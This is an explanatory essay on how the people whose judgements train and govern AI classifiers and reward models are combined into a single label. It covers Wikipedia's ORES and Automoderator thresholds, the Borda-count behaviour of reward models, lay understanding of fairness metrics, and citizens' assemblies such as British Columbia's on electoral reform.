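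The ORES team at first fixed a set of thresholds in the system's configuration. It later let users request their own because, it explained, they wanted thresholds "that matched their own operational concerns" (quoted in Techdirt, 2020). In an example from *ORES* (2019), Halfaker and Geiger's paper on the system, a user asks to catch at least 75% of damaging edits while leaving as few edits as possible to review, and the service returns a threshold of 0.32. This is a small working version of Christiano's division of labour, with software in the experts' role.

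The returned score may overstate the chance that an edit is damaging. According to *Wikipedia ORES Explorer* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), the training of ORES gave each damaging edit ten times the weight of a harmless one. In a perfectly fitted classifier, an edit with probability *q* of being damaging would then score 10*q* ÷ (10*q* + 1 − *q*) instead of *q*. An edit with a 9% chance of being damaging would score 0.5, and with the same weighting the ten annotators' comment would score 0.87 instead of 0.40. Ye and colleagues found that some tool designers use 50% as the threshold because it looks like the default. They may be treating a missed damaging edit as ten times as bad as a false alarm without realising it.

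Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES, including editors, tool developers and researchers. They found no obvious conflicts between these groups, which shared values such as reducing the work of maintaining Wikipedia, encouraging a diverse range of editors and keeping human judgement as the final authority. But some of these values conflicted with each other. For example, a lower threshold for flagging edits catches more damage but also flags more good edits by newcomers, who may then leave.

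Ye and colleagues built a website to illustrate these trade-offs, with a slider that shows how the errors change with the threshold. They interviewed ten people as they used it, half of them from outside Wikipedia. Those designing a review tool chose a threshold of 0.48 on average, and those designing an automatic bot chose 0.61. The higher threshold for the bot makes sense because nobody checks its decision before it undoes an edit.

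Less reassuringly, seven of the ten wanted to keep accuracy high before considering anything else. But 96% of the edits in the original training data were harmless, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been 96% accurate on that data. Seven also saw the classifier's harsher treatment of newcomers as natural and weren't particularly concerned about fairness.

Discussion may correct some of this. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, held four online workshops with 15 members of the English and Dutch Wikipedias. Each participant first chose a threshold alone and explained why in writing. The group then compared the choices in a table showing the effects on newcomers, experienced editors and anonymous editors, and tried to agree on a proposal. Of the 14 people who answered the surveys, nine prioritized overall accuracy before the workshop and five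 did afterwards. Their average rating of their own understanding of ORES rose from 5.4 to 7.6 out of 10.

Only two of the four groups agreed on a threshold. Some of the disagreement reflected different ways of working rather than different values. One English editor, who reviews edits only occasionally, wanted few false alarms, while another wanted a long list to check for herself. Dutch participants also questioned whether their small community needed ORES at all, a question that a vote on thresholds alone would have left out.

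Participants had trouble with the terms "false positive" and "false negative", and the paper swaps their meanings in one passage. An assembly would do better with phrases such as "good edits flagged" and "damaging edits missed". The workshops were an exercise and did not change the thresholds Wikipedia used.

Automoderator, a newer tool, gives communities control over automated reverts. It uses a model to predict whether editors will revert an edit, and undoes edits that score above a threshold. According to Lo and Walton's *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* (2024), each language edition has to request the tool, and its administrators can then configure it or turn it off. One proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's public task tracker, was to present the threshold as a "caution level" while letting users change the number directly. Chris Albon of the Wikimedia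 Foundation recalls that the Turkish Wikipedia set the threshold at about 0.985, which restricts the tool to near-certain cases.

The Automoderator team also gave editors a spreadsheet for comparing their own judgements with the tool's before adopting it. This matters because a single bad prediction can't show whether a threshold is too high or too low, and *ORES-Inspect* (2024) observes that most feedback on Wikipedia's models starts when someone happens to notice one.

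Automoderator shows that a community can hold binding authority over a threshold. But administrators control the setting, and Lo and Walton acknowledge that those who respond to requests for feedback are self-selected. Also, the tool's score predicts what editors will do to an edit rather than measuring how many of them would object.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Chatbots have no equivalent threshold. But if annotators want different things, training the reward model still combines their preferences somehow, even if nobody has decided how.

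The standard procedure trains the reward model with the same cross-entropy loss as above, using the share of people who prefer one reply to the other as the target. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that this procedure ranks replies by their Borda count, which here is the average share of people who prefer a reply to each alternative. This gives the same order as the food charity's points system. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them, so real reward models only approximate the result.

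Suppose a user asks a sensitive medical question, and ten annotators compare a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Six rank them in that order. The other four rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| Reply | Preferred to the full answer | Preferred to the cautious answer | Preferred to the refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
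| Cautious answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full answer would beat each of the others in a majority vote, but the reward model gives the cautious answer the highest score. That may well be a good compromise, but nobody chose it. If the developers had left refusals out of the comparisons, the full answer would have won by 60% to 40%, even though all ten annotators prefer the cautious answer to the refusal. The winner can therefore depend on which replies the developers include.

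Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the six who like the full answer best falsely say they prefer a refusal to a cautious answer, the cautious answer's Borda count drops to 40% and the full answer wins.

Comparisons don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. If mentioning the grants takes one unit of benefit from each of the 80% who are well off and gives ten units to each of the other 20%, the average user gains 1.2 units. But the reward model learns only that 80% of users prefer to leave the grants out.

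The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so a public body that wanted the strength of preferences to count would have to change what annotators are asked. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores, much as a soft label keeps a range of answers. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, using jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32%, but the figure fell to 13% when the researchers applied a more cautious rule and judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range. This version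 was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

### What to ask the public

Bachmann and colleagues say that loss functions and training objectives call for collective input, because they can build in trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety and cost. They consider a model's architectural details usually too specialised for the public to decide directly, though people may have views on the resulting properties. The choice between a hard and a soft label seems to belong with those details. People can say how many objections should be enough to remove a comment, but few can have a considered view on whether the training target should be 0 or 0.40.

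Experts can then work backwards from the answer. If the public might want to change the number later, developers need to keep at least the soft label, and preferably every annotator's answer. They also have to convert model scores back into numbers of objectors, since a weighting like the one in ORES can turn four objectors out of ten into a score of 0.87. If an assembly cares who objects as well as how many, it will have to settle both the threshold and the group weights.

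For chatbots, the corresponding question is what an assistant should do when most people like a reply but a few consider it seriously harmful. An assembly could discuss examples of such replies without hearing about the Borda count, but developers would still have to show that the reward model matches the assembly's answer.

An assembly should decide separately how to handle close cases, because the predictions are imprecise and a single cutoff will treat many similar comments differently. It could tell a platform to remove comments automatically when at least six people in ten would object, leave them up when no more than two in ten would, and have a person review the rest. Before settling on the range for human review, members should see how many comments the reviewers would have to read, because a wide range could be expensive.

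A review range could also help a divided group. A participant in one of the Dutch workshops proposed combining one colleague's low threshold with another's high one, and showing an "orange light" for edits in between. If a person reviews comments with four, five or six objections, people who want to act at four and people who want to wait for seven can both get part of what they want.

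## What lay people understand of technical rules

An assembly member who says that four objections out of ten should be enough to remove a comment may not know how many comments that rule would remove. Whether lay people can govern a label rule depends on what they need to understand to do it.

### Three levels of understanding

Intelligibility, the degree to which people without training can grasp a rule, has three levels:

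1. Applying the rule to a case, such as working out which label one comment gets.
2. Predicting what the rule does across many cases, including ones nobody had in mind when they chose it.
3. Judging what is at stake: who gains, who loses and how much it matters.

Someone who has received a lot of abuse online may be excellent at judging the stakes but unable to calculate a weighted average, while the reverse may be true of a statistician.

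People can apply a rule such as equal weight per group without being able to predict its effects. Most adults could follow the sum that gives the ten annotators' comment a score of 57%, and they might conclude that the rule protects group B. But suppose another comment insults group A, and six of the seven annotators from group A call it toxic while nobody from group B does. Majority vote labels it "toxic" by six to four. Under equal weight its score is (6/7 + 0/3) ÷ 2 = 43%, so the label becomes "not toxic". Equal weight gives group B more influence than majority vote does over every comment, including comments about group A. Leaving ties aside, it reverses the majority in only these two of the 32 possible combinations of objectors.

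People who govern a rule need to judge the stakes and have reliable predictions of what the rule will do, though experts can help with the predictions. A council that sets a speed limit can leave the physics of braking to engineers, but it needs to know roughly how many deaths and how much delay to expect from each limit. Being able to apply the rule is mainly useful as a check on the experts, because a participant who can label a few comments by hand can catch some of their mistakes.

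| Choice | Applying it to one comment | Predicting its effects | Judging what is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the jury | Easy: count the jurors' votes | Moderate: people in the same group disagree, so seats don't guarantee votes | Should the people a comment targets have more say about it? |
| How much a minority's objection counts | Easy with a sum, harder with a product | Hard: it depends on how often each split occurs | When should serious harm to a few outweigh the majority's view? |
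| One label or a spread | Hard: neither target settles what happens to the comment | Hard: it depends on the threshold and the model's accuracy | How many objections are enough, and should others be able to reconsider later? |

The difficulty ratings are informed guesses, because nobody seems to have tested lay people on label aggregation rules. They suggest that lay people could discuss the stakes of all three choices but would need the most help predicting effects.

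### Testing people on fairness rules

The closest tests of comprehension concern fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare how a system treats different groups. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two online surveys of adults whose ethnicity and education roughly matched the US population. Participants read about a decision, such as hiring, and a rule for making it fairly, then answered nine questions, usually with the rule still in view.

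The 147 people in the first survey all got the simplest rule, demographic parity. In the hiring version, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. Some questions asked people to apply the rule. For example, if 100 men and 200 women apply and ten men get offers, how many women should? (Twenty.) Others asked about its consequences, such as whether it always lets the manager hire only the best-qualified applicants. (It doesn't.)

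The average score was 6.2 out of nine. Someone guessing at random would average four, because two questions had four options and seven had two. People who said they had applied only the given rule averaged 7.1. The 57 people who said they had used their own ideas of fairness, wholly or partly, averaged less than five. They were also worse at explaining the rule, which suggests they had failed to understand it rather than rejected it.

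In the second survey, 349 people each received one of four rules. The table shows how much lower people who received the other rules scored than those who received demographic parity, adjusted for education.

| Rule | What it requires | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal shares of male and female applicants get offers | – |
| Equal opportunity, false positives | Equal shares of unqualified men and women get offers | 5 points lower |
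| Equalized odds | Equal shares of qualified men and women miss out, and equal shares of unqualified men and women get offers | 8 points lower |
| Equal opportunity, false negatives | Equal shares of qualified men and women miss out | 11 points lower |

Only the last difference was significant under the researchers' strict test. Several participants couldn't see why a company would turn down qualified people. The wording may be part of the reason. If equal shares of qualified men and women miss out, equal shares also get offers. The survey didn't test this more natural description of the same rule.

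The scores are less precise than they appear. Saha and colleagues dropped questions whose answers bore little relation to the rest, leaving between four and eight for each rule. Participants got 53% of the remaining questions right on average, compared with about 40% expected from random guessing. The hardest rule kept only four questions, and guessing would get 38% of them right, compared with 43% for demographic parity. Some of the 11-point gap may therefore come from the mix of questions.

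People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. In an assembly that mirrors the population, members with degrees may therefore dominate a technical discussion, even though Saha and colleagues expect biased systems to harm marginalised people most.

Confidence was a poor guide to comprehension. In the first survey, people who felt sure they could apply the rule tended to score higher, but in the second, confidence and scores were unrelated. An organiser therefore learns very little by asking members whether they have understood.

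Approval was also a poor guide to understanding. In the first survey, people who disagreed with demographic parity had an average comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The same tendency appeared in the second survey but was very weak (a correlation of −0.11). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule may notice its trade-offs and like it less. They also consider a more worrying possibility, that the people least able to spot a problem are the least likely to protest.

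These participants spent about 15 minutes alone with a written explanation. Members of the assemblies that chose voting systems had months and could question experts, so the surveys probably underestimate what an assembly could learn. But the surveys do suggest that a short consultation with a well-written leaflet won't be enough.

### Preferring a rule without mastering it

People can favour an aggregation rule they find hard to follow. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which computer scientists call the greedy rule. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together from their shares.

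Suppose ten voters have 100 francs to spend. Six want two projects in the north that cost 50 francs each, and the other four want one in the south that costs 40. The greedy rule funds both northern projects and leaves the south with nothing. Under equal shares, each voter holds ten francs. The six northerners pay for one project and have ten francs left, which isn't enough for the other. The four southerners have exactly the 40 francs theirs costs.

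Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, showed 180 students in Zurich the results of a fictional vote under the greedy rule and under equal shares. Before anyone explained the rules, 87% considered the equal-shares result fairer. The researchers then gave a third of the students an explanation of each rule. In that group, 87% said they understood the greedy rule "a lot" or "a great deal", and 49% said the same of equal shares. They still rated equal shares as fairer, and the explanation widened the gap between the fairness ratings.

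Another third saw pie charts of how each result divided the money between districts and types of project. Their fairness rating for equal shares rose from 0.64 to 0.97 on a scale from −2 to 2, a smaller rise than among those who learned how the rule works (0.54 to 1.03). The pie-chart group's rating for the greedy rule fell to −0.31. So it seems people can form a view about an aggregation rule from its consequences alone.

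This analogy is encouraging for minority weighting, but the students rated their own understanding, and Saha and colleagues give good reason to distrust such ratings. One of the researchers had also helped invent the Method of Equal Shares. That doesn't make the explanations unfair, but an assembly would want a critic of the rule to check them.

Lay people don't always favour newer rules. Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, asked 215 non-experts what they considered fair or desirable in simple budgeting problems. Some modern aggregation methods differed greatly from what participants expected, while more standard ones came closer. Participants also didn't always consider the fair outcome desirable, so an assembly could get different answers depending on whether it asked what was fair or what was desirable. The study didn't cover the method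 of equal shares.

The Swiss city of Aarau drew on early results from the Zurich experiment when it ran its first participatory budget in 2023. It chose the equal shares rule, explained it on its website before the vote, and afterwards published how the money was spread across districts. The rule funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded seven. About 1,800 residents voted, but the city had already chosen the aggregation rule, so officials explained it to the public rather than letting the public set it.

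### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanations

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, which are small citizens' assemblies, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. They are the best comparison for what happens when lay people have several days to learn. Each jury had 18 members, lasted five days and paid members £500. The organisers chose members who roughly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and who held a similar mix of prior views on automated decisions.

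The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. They heard from expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios in small groups, and voted for one of three systems in each scenario. The first system gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert. The third gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

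| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit these differences. In the medical scenarios, they talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys, and thought patients cared more about getting a transplant than about why they had matched. One group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." For job applicants and offenders, they valued an explanation because it could help people improve their prospects and expose bias in the data. They emphasized accuracy little in recruitment because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job.

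They did not need to know how a neural network works to do this. They were judging what was at stake, and they distinguished between settings, which a general right to an explanation would not do. An assembly on labels might similarly want different rules for hate speech and spam, so organisers should be wary of asking it for one rule for everything.

The two juries agreed on most scenarios but not on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, while in Manchester the votes split evenly among the three systems. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators. With only one jury, the organisers would have reported either a clear preference or none, depending on the city. A public body setting a label rule should perhaps convene at least two assemblies and treat any disagreement between them as a warning.

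The Information Commissioner's Office, which had helped to fund the juries, and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries' findings in their guidance on explaining AI decisions. But the organisations that received this advice were free to interpret it.

### Lay people who set the metrics themselves

In two later studies, people without AI training did something closer to setting a formula. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) gave 18 people an hour each with a tool that explained eight fairness metrics for a system that rates people's credit and let them click through individual applicants to see where each figure came from. Nobody's first choice was demographic parity, the metric researchers use most. The most popular first choice was a metric that compares people in similar circumstances, such as women and men with similar jobs.

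The participants then met in three teams for another hour to agree on a metric without help from the researchers. One team narrowed the list by majority vote. Another insisted on unanimity and got stuck. In the third, a few people dominated the debate. All three eventually compromised by combining a metric for groups with one or two for individuals.

Discussion helped some people understand the metrics better, but eight participants found the tool mentally demanding, and one called comparing metrics "mind-twisting". Even if participants agree to use two metrics, a lender may be unable to satisfy both, because improving a system on one can make it worse on the other. Similarly, a divided assembly might endorse both majority vote and equal weight per group, and leave developers to decide which applies when they conflict.

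In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), participants spent nearly two hours choosing which characteristics of applicants to check for unfairness, matching a metric to each, and setting the largest gap they would accept. They could also describe a metric of their own. Many of their concerns went well beyond legally protected characteristics such as age and gender, and their thresholds tended to be stricter than those experts use. This suggests that lay people can add options that experts leave out. But 29 of the 30 people recruited had a university degree, and a researcher sat with each of them to answer questions, so a cross-section of the public working alone would probably do less well.

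### How experts can steer the answer

A sceptic can accept that lay people have sensible views about the stakes and still doubt that they would govern anything, because experts write the question, choose the options and explain them. Experts could settle the result at any of these steps, before members arrive.

The design of the citizens' juries may have influenced the jurors' votes, even though an independent panel checked the materials for bias. Jurors had to assume that more explanation means less accuracy, but Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice rather than to reflect real systems. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke survivors, but in the others they heard from people who would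 use the system, such as recruiters. Hearing from a rejected job applicant or a former prisoner might have changed some votes.

Better comprehension wouldn't solve this. In the survey behind *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, researchers told participants that more accurate systems are often less explainable, then tested whether they understood the instructions. Such a test can confirm that people understood a premise, but it gives them no way to question it.

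Wording can also bias people's answers. Luo and colleagues asked for "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept". Few people like to accept unfairness, so participants might have chosen looser thresholds if the question had mentioned a difference in approval rates instead. For a label rule, asking "How many people must be hurt before we act?" would probably produce a lower threshold than asking "How many complaints should it take to silence someone?"

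Control over the options people are given is harder to notice than a loaded question. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that experts chose the metrics in their 2024 study. In the 2025 study, four of the 30 participants judged fairness by what information the system should use rather than by its results, and the researchers left their answers out of the analysis. That was reasonable in a study of how people judge results, but a public body that did the same would be excluding citizens because they judged fairness on different grounds.

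Sometimes the option missing from a consultation is to have no system at all. Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to select welfare applications for further investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, officials sought advice from a council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center describes a critic, de Zwart, who believed that no technical adjustment could remove the risk to welfare recipients' rights. Someone with that view would gain little from choosing between versions of the algorithm. The Dutch Wikipedia editors who questioned whether they needed an automated classifier were in a similar position.

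If members also overestimate how much they understand, they may not notice any of this. An assembly could then sincerely and confidently approve its advisers' preferred rule by a large majority, and the platform could present the rule as the public's choice.

### Letting members see the consequences

Organisers can't remove framing, but they can make it much easier for members to see what they are choosing. The simplest aid is a set of worked cases. A table of all 32 combinations of objectors would fit on one page, and members could use it to find the comment about group A that equal weight leaves up. They could then predict the labels on some new comments and check their predictions against the rule's output, which would reveal gaps in understanding that self-ratings miss. Saha and colleagues told participants that the study was testing the description rather than the reader. An assembly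 should likewise rewrite its explanation when many members fail its tests.

Visual aids can help people understand the error rates. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes research by Shen and colleagues on confusion matrices, the tables that count each kind of correct and incorrect decision a system makes. In interviews with seven people and a survey of 102, people had trouble with both the terminology and the layout. Of four alternative designs, they liked a flow chart best and a bar chart second. People can prefer a chart without understanding it, but charts did help people find the best option in Moore and colleagues' experiment on health policies when the sum and the product agreed.

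Even with worked cases and charts, members can't tell how often each situation arises. To show them, experts could apply each proposed rule to a dataset that keeps every annotator's answer and report how many labels change in each direction. Members should also read a random sample of the affected comments, because advisers who picked the examples could make almost any rule look good. Even a fair simulation covers only past comments, and people may write differently once they know the rule.

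The list of rules offered to members needs separate safeguards. Members could have the right to add a rule, reject every option or call their own witnesses, and experts who disagree could each prepare a simulation. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes that when software selects arguments for citizens in a deliberative poll, they should be able to work out why they saw the ones they did. Under this proposal, a language model may help someone express an argument but shouldn't decide unaccountably which arguments others see. An assembly could apply the same standard to its briefing papers by publishing how the organisers chose the rules, witnesses and comments.

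It would also be unfair to hold assembly members to a standard that other lawmakers don't meet. Legislators vote on bank capital and drug safety without being able to do the underlying calculations, and few people conclude that only bankers and pharmacologists should vote on them. There is little evidence on how legislators would score on a test like Saha's. Legislators do have staff, committees and years in office to correct their mistakes, and voters can remove them. Lawmaking authority doesn't require technical mastery, but a few days of briefings may not be an adequate substitute for that support.

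*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how public consultations contributed to a new algorithm for allocating donor kidneys. It quotes the scholar David Robinson, who credits the process with improving more people's health and allocating organs more fairly. Patients and advocates worked on the trade-offs alongside experts, so this is evidence for collaboration rather than for lay people working alone.

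### Stating values, setting limits or diagnosing faults

Some people who favour assemblies would keep them away from technical work. Xiyue (2026) distinguishes four tasks in a forum post from August, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Assemblies are well suited to stating values, including how much risk a society should accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs speed and specialised knowledge and may involve dangerous information. Officials have to respond to emergencies, but an assembly can help set limits in advance on what they may do.

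Choosing a label rule is very different from diagnosing an incident. It is not urgent and involves few dangerous secrets, although publishing an exact threshold might help people write abuse that stays just below it. Specialised knowledge is the only one of Xiyue's reasons that applies strongly, and it is needed mostly for predicting a rule's effects, which experts can help with.

Values alone won't produce an aggregation rule, even though choosing one looks more like a statement of values than a technical decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which argues for opening the design of public-sector AI to public deliberation, cites earlier work recommending that participation focus on the values and policies in the code instead of technical design decisions. For label aggregation, that would leave too much to the developers, who could defend very different formulas as fair. Schneiders,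 Arcanjo and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in three public workshops on AI agents, described in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*. Their main challenges included finding a language that experts and lay people share, and turning participants' speculative ideas into something engineers can build.

Setting limits in advance is probably the closest match to what lay people understand. An assembly could require human review before a comment is labeled "not toxic" if every annotator from the group it targets objects. It could also bar people outside a group from overruling that group's nearly unanimous objection to an insult aimed at it. Developers would then look for a formula that respects both limits and show the assembly what else the formula does. Giving all annotators equal weight on every comment would break the second limit in the case of the insult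 to group A. Members could see this by checking that one comment, without predicting the effect on a million.

If the resulting classifier starts flagging a harmless dialect, engineers are better placed than an assembly to find out why. A reconvened assembly could judge whether the platform noticed soon enough and kept to the limits.

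## Citizens' assemblies and the choice of a voting rule

Three citizens' assemblies in Canada have recommended a rule for electing politicians. Their work was similar to choosing a rule for combining people's labels on comments, since members learned about several technical rules, compared their effects and picked one. British Columbia's assembly met in 2004, Ontario's in 2006 and 2007, and Yukon's in 2024. All three proposed replacing first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins, but all three places still use it.

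A voting rule can change who wins without anyone changing their vote. Elections Yukon's voter guide, *Plebiscite*, shows this with 1,000 imaginary ballots. Under ranked voting, voters number the candidates in order of preference. Officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has more than half of the remaining ballots.

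| Candidate | First choices | After C is out | After A is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 290 | – |
| B | 350 | 370 | 460 |
| C | 100 | – | – |
| D | 300 | 330 | 475 |
| Ballots still counting | 1,000 | 990 | 935 |

B wins under first past the post and D wins under ranked voting. Whether D has a majority also depends on which voters are counted, because D's 475 votes are more than half of the 935 voters who ranked at least one finalist but less than half of all 1,000 voters.

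The guide adds that in Australia's 2022 elections, about 11% of candidates who led after the first count lost. Voters can learn how to apply the rule from a worked example, and a figure like this helps them predict its effects.

### How British Columbia's assembly worked

In British Columbia's 1996 election, the Liberals won the most votes but the New Democrats won the most seats. In 2001 the Liberals won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. They had promised a citizens' assembly to examine the voting system, and it began work in January 2004.

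Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, gives the fullest account. She attended all but one of the weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of the members. Staff wrote to 200 randomly chosen voters in each district, and about 7.5% replied that they were interested. At local meetings, staff drew the names of one man and one woman per district from a hat. No Indigenous candidate was drawn, so the chair added two seats and drew an Indigenous man and woman to fill them, bringing the total to 160 members. Each member received C$150 per meeting day.

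Members spent six weekends over about 12 weeks learning about five families of voting systems. Two political scientists lectured, and graduate students led discussions in small groups that changed each weekend. Most of the members Lang interviewed hadn't known that other voting systems existed. Even so, only one of 161 people, a figure that includes the chair, withdrew in eleven months, according to the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004).

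In May and June, members held 50 public hearings and heard more than 350 presentations. They also received 1,604 written submissions. Members learned from the hearings how strongly people felt, but heard few new arguments. Audiences often answered "that's your job" when members asked them which trade-offs to make.

In the autumn, before comparing any voting systems, small groups each named their three most important values and their least important one. The assembly settled on local representation, proportionality (a party's share of seats should match its share of votes) and choice for voters. Every group put "strong majority government" last, which ruled out the main argument for the existing system. The exercise narrowed the field to two systems, although some members had thought it unimportant.

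One was mixed member proportional, in which people vote for a local representative and a party, and extra seats from party lists make the overall result more proportional. The other was the single transferable vote (STV), in which each district elects several representatives and voters rank the candidates. With 100 voters and four seats, a candidate needs 21 votes to win, because no more than four candidates can get that many. Votes that a winner doesn't need and votes for eliminated candidates pass to those voters' next choices.

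Under STV, minorities have more influence when districts have more seats. A group that votes together needs just over a fifth of the votes to be sure of a seat in a four-seat district, but just over a third in a two-seat one. However, larger districts put representatives further from the people they serve, and one northern member said that more than two representatives per district would be ridiculous in his area. The assembly therefore faced a choice like the one about minority weighting, in which members had to trade off minority influence against closeness to their representatives.

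Members designed a version of each system and then debated them for about three hours. They chose STV by 123 votes to 31, and the next day more than nine in ten voted to recommend STV over first past the post.

### Whether the members made up their own minds

Blais, Carty and Fournier (2009), in *Do citizens' assemblies make reasoned choices?*, note that members recommended a system few had heard of at the start. This is good evidence that lay people can learn about an unfamiliar aggregation rule, but weaker evidence that the members reached their conclusion independently. Carty is not a neutral judge, since he was the assembly's chief research officer and gave many of the lectures.

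The best evidence of the members' independence is that they disputed what they were taught. The lecturers presented stable government as the main virtue of first past the post. Members replied that a stable government can ignore voters between elections. Some group facilitators dismissed this as a quibble about words, but Lang considers it substantive. The objection helps explain why every group put majority government last.

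The members also departed from what the public told them. *Institutional design and citizen deliberation* (2009), a chapter in a book about the assembly, reports that people who addressed the assembly overwhelmingly supported the mixed system. A nurses' union and the Green Party's campaign had promoted that system at hearing after hearing. Members discounted these presentations partly because the speakers couldn't answer detailed questions. An assembly on labels should expect similar campaigns from advocacy groups and technology companies, and questioning the speakers seems a reasonable response.

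Staff had more influence than campaigners. Lang (2009) notes in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums* that social scientists have long known that whoever controls the agenda can control the outcome. The written mandate didn't say whether members could recommend a larger legislature, but staff advised them to keep to 79 seats. Under the mixed system, list seats would then have come out of the 79, making local districts even bigger in a province where the two largest already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. Several members said afterwards that this advice probably tilted the decision towards STV.

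Staff also suggested designing STV first because it was easier. It needed about five further decisions, while the mixed system needed fifteen or sixteen, many of which affected one another. Members finished STV in a weekend and went home pleased, then struggled with the mixed system and left it incomplete. They therefore compared a finished proposal with an unfinished one, though the order may have made sense for teaching.

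The same could easily happen with labels. "Give each group equal weight" takes one sentence, whereas a conditional jury needs a list of groups, a way to detect what each comment is about and a plan for comments that concern several groups. Organisers should have every option worked out in equal detail before members vote, and should let members settle any dispute about the mandate that could affect the result. Lang recommends something similar, although most of the members she interviewed didn't want more control over procedure.

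### Whose interests members heard

Urban members made significant compromises for rural members. Early on, a random draw had put several rural members in the same discussion group, where they found that they all felt cut off from the legislature in the far south. A persistent advocate from the north persuaded others. Rural members could also express what they wanted as local representation, already a standard criterion for judging voting systems.

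Women and Indigenous people had less success. Women made up half the assembly but disagreed about whether to try to get more women elected, and several vocal members thought the subject was not up for discussion. One woman told Lang that the representation of women and Indigenous people was "pretty much" a taboo subject. The two Indigenous members didn't feel able to speak for all the province's Indigenous peoples. Advocates for both groups also had trouble naming any feature of a voting system that was certain to help.

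Random selection may bring in people from a minority without getting the minority's case heard. Visible minorities made up 22% of the province but 11% of the assembly, and few members of any background wanted to act as a group's advocate. Most said they were there to represent their own experience or their district. A member of group B in an assembly on labels might feel the same way, and shouldn't have to explain abuse to the others because no one invited a witness to do it.

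Minority views also tended to drop out when groups reported back, because each small group had to agree on its top three preferences to present to the full assembly. In effect, the assembly gave each discussion a hard label. Reporting how many members held each view would have been closer to a soft label and would have taken almost no extra effort.

Politicians had no part in the discussions either, because the government kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. One member realised only after the decision that she had never considered how STV would work for a political party. One federal politician compared the process to designing a health system without asking doctors and nurses. Lang thinks that politicians' evidence probably wouldn't have changed the vote, but that leaving them out may have made them less willing to carry out the result. This is a reason for an assembly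 choosing a label aggregation rule to hear from the engineers and moderators who would apply it, as witnesses without a vote.

### What happened when everyone voted

| | British Columbia | Ontario | Yukon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 | 103 | 38 |
| Time | 11 months | 8 months | 4 weekends |
| Proposal | STV | Mixed member proportional | Ranked voting |
| Support in the assembly | 123 to 31 over the mixed system | 94 to 8 | Consensus |
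| Support in the public vote | 57.69% in 2005, 39.09% in 2009 | 36.82% in 2007 | 56.2% in 2025 |

British Columbia's government had agreed to put any proposal to a binding referendum in May 2005. To pass, STV needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the districts. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.69% of the total vote, so it failed.

In polls taken both three weeks and three days before the referendum, two-thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about it. The government had set aside little money to inform voters because it wanted to stay neutral. Lang cites surveys in which people who knew something about the assembly were more likely to vote for STV. They may have trusted a group of ordinary citizens to study the matter for them, or people who already wanted reform may have paid more attention.

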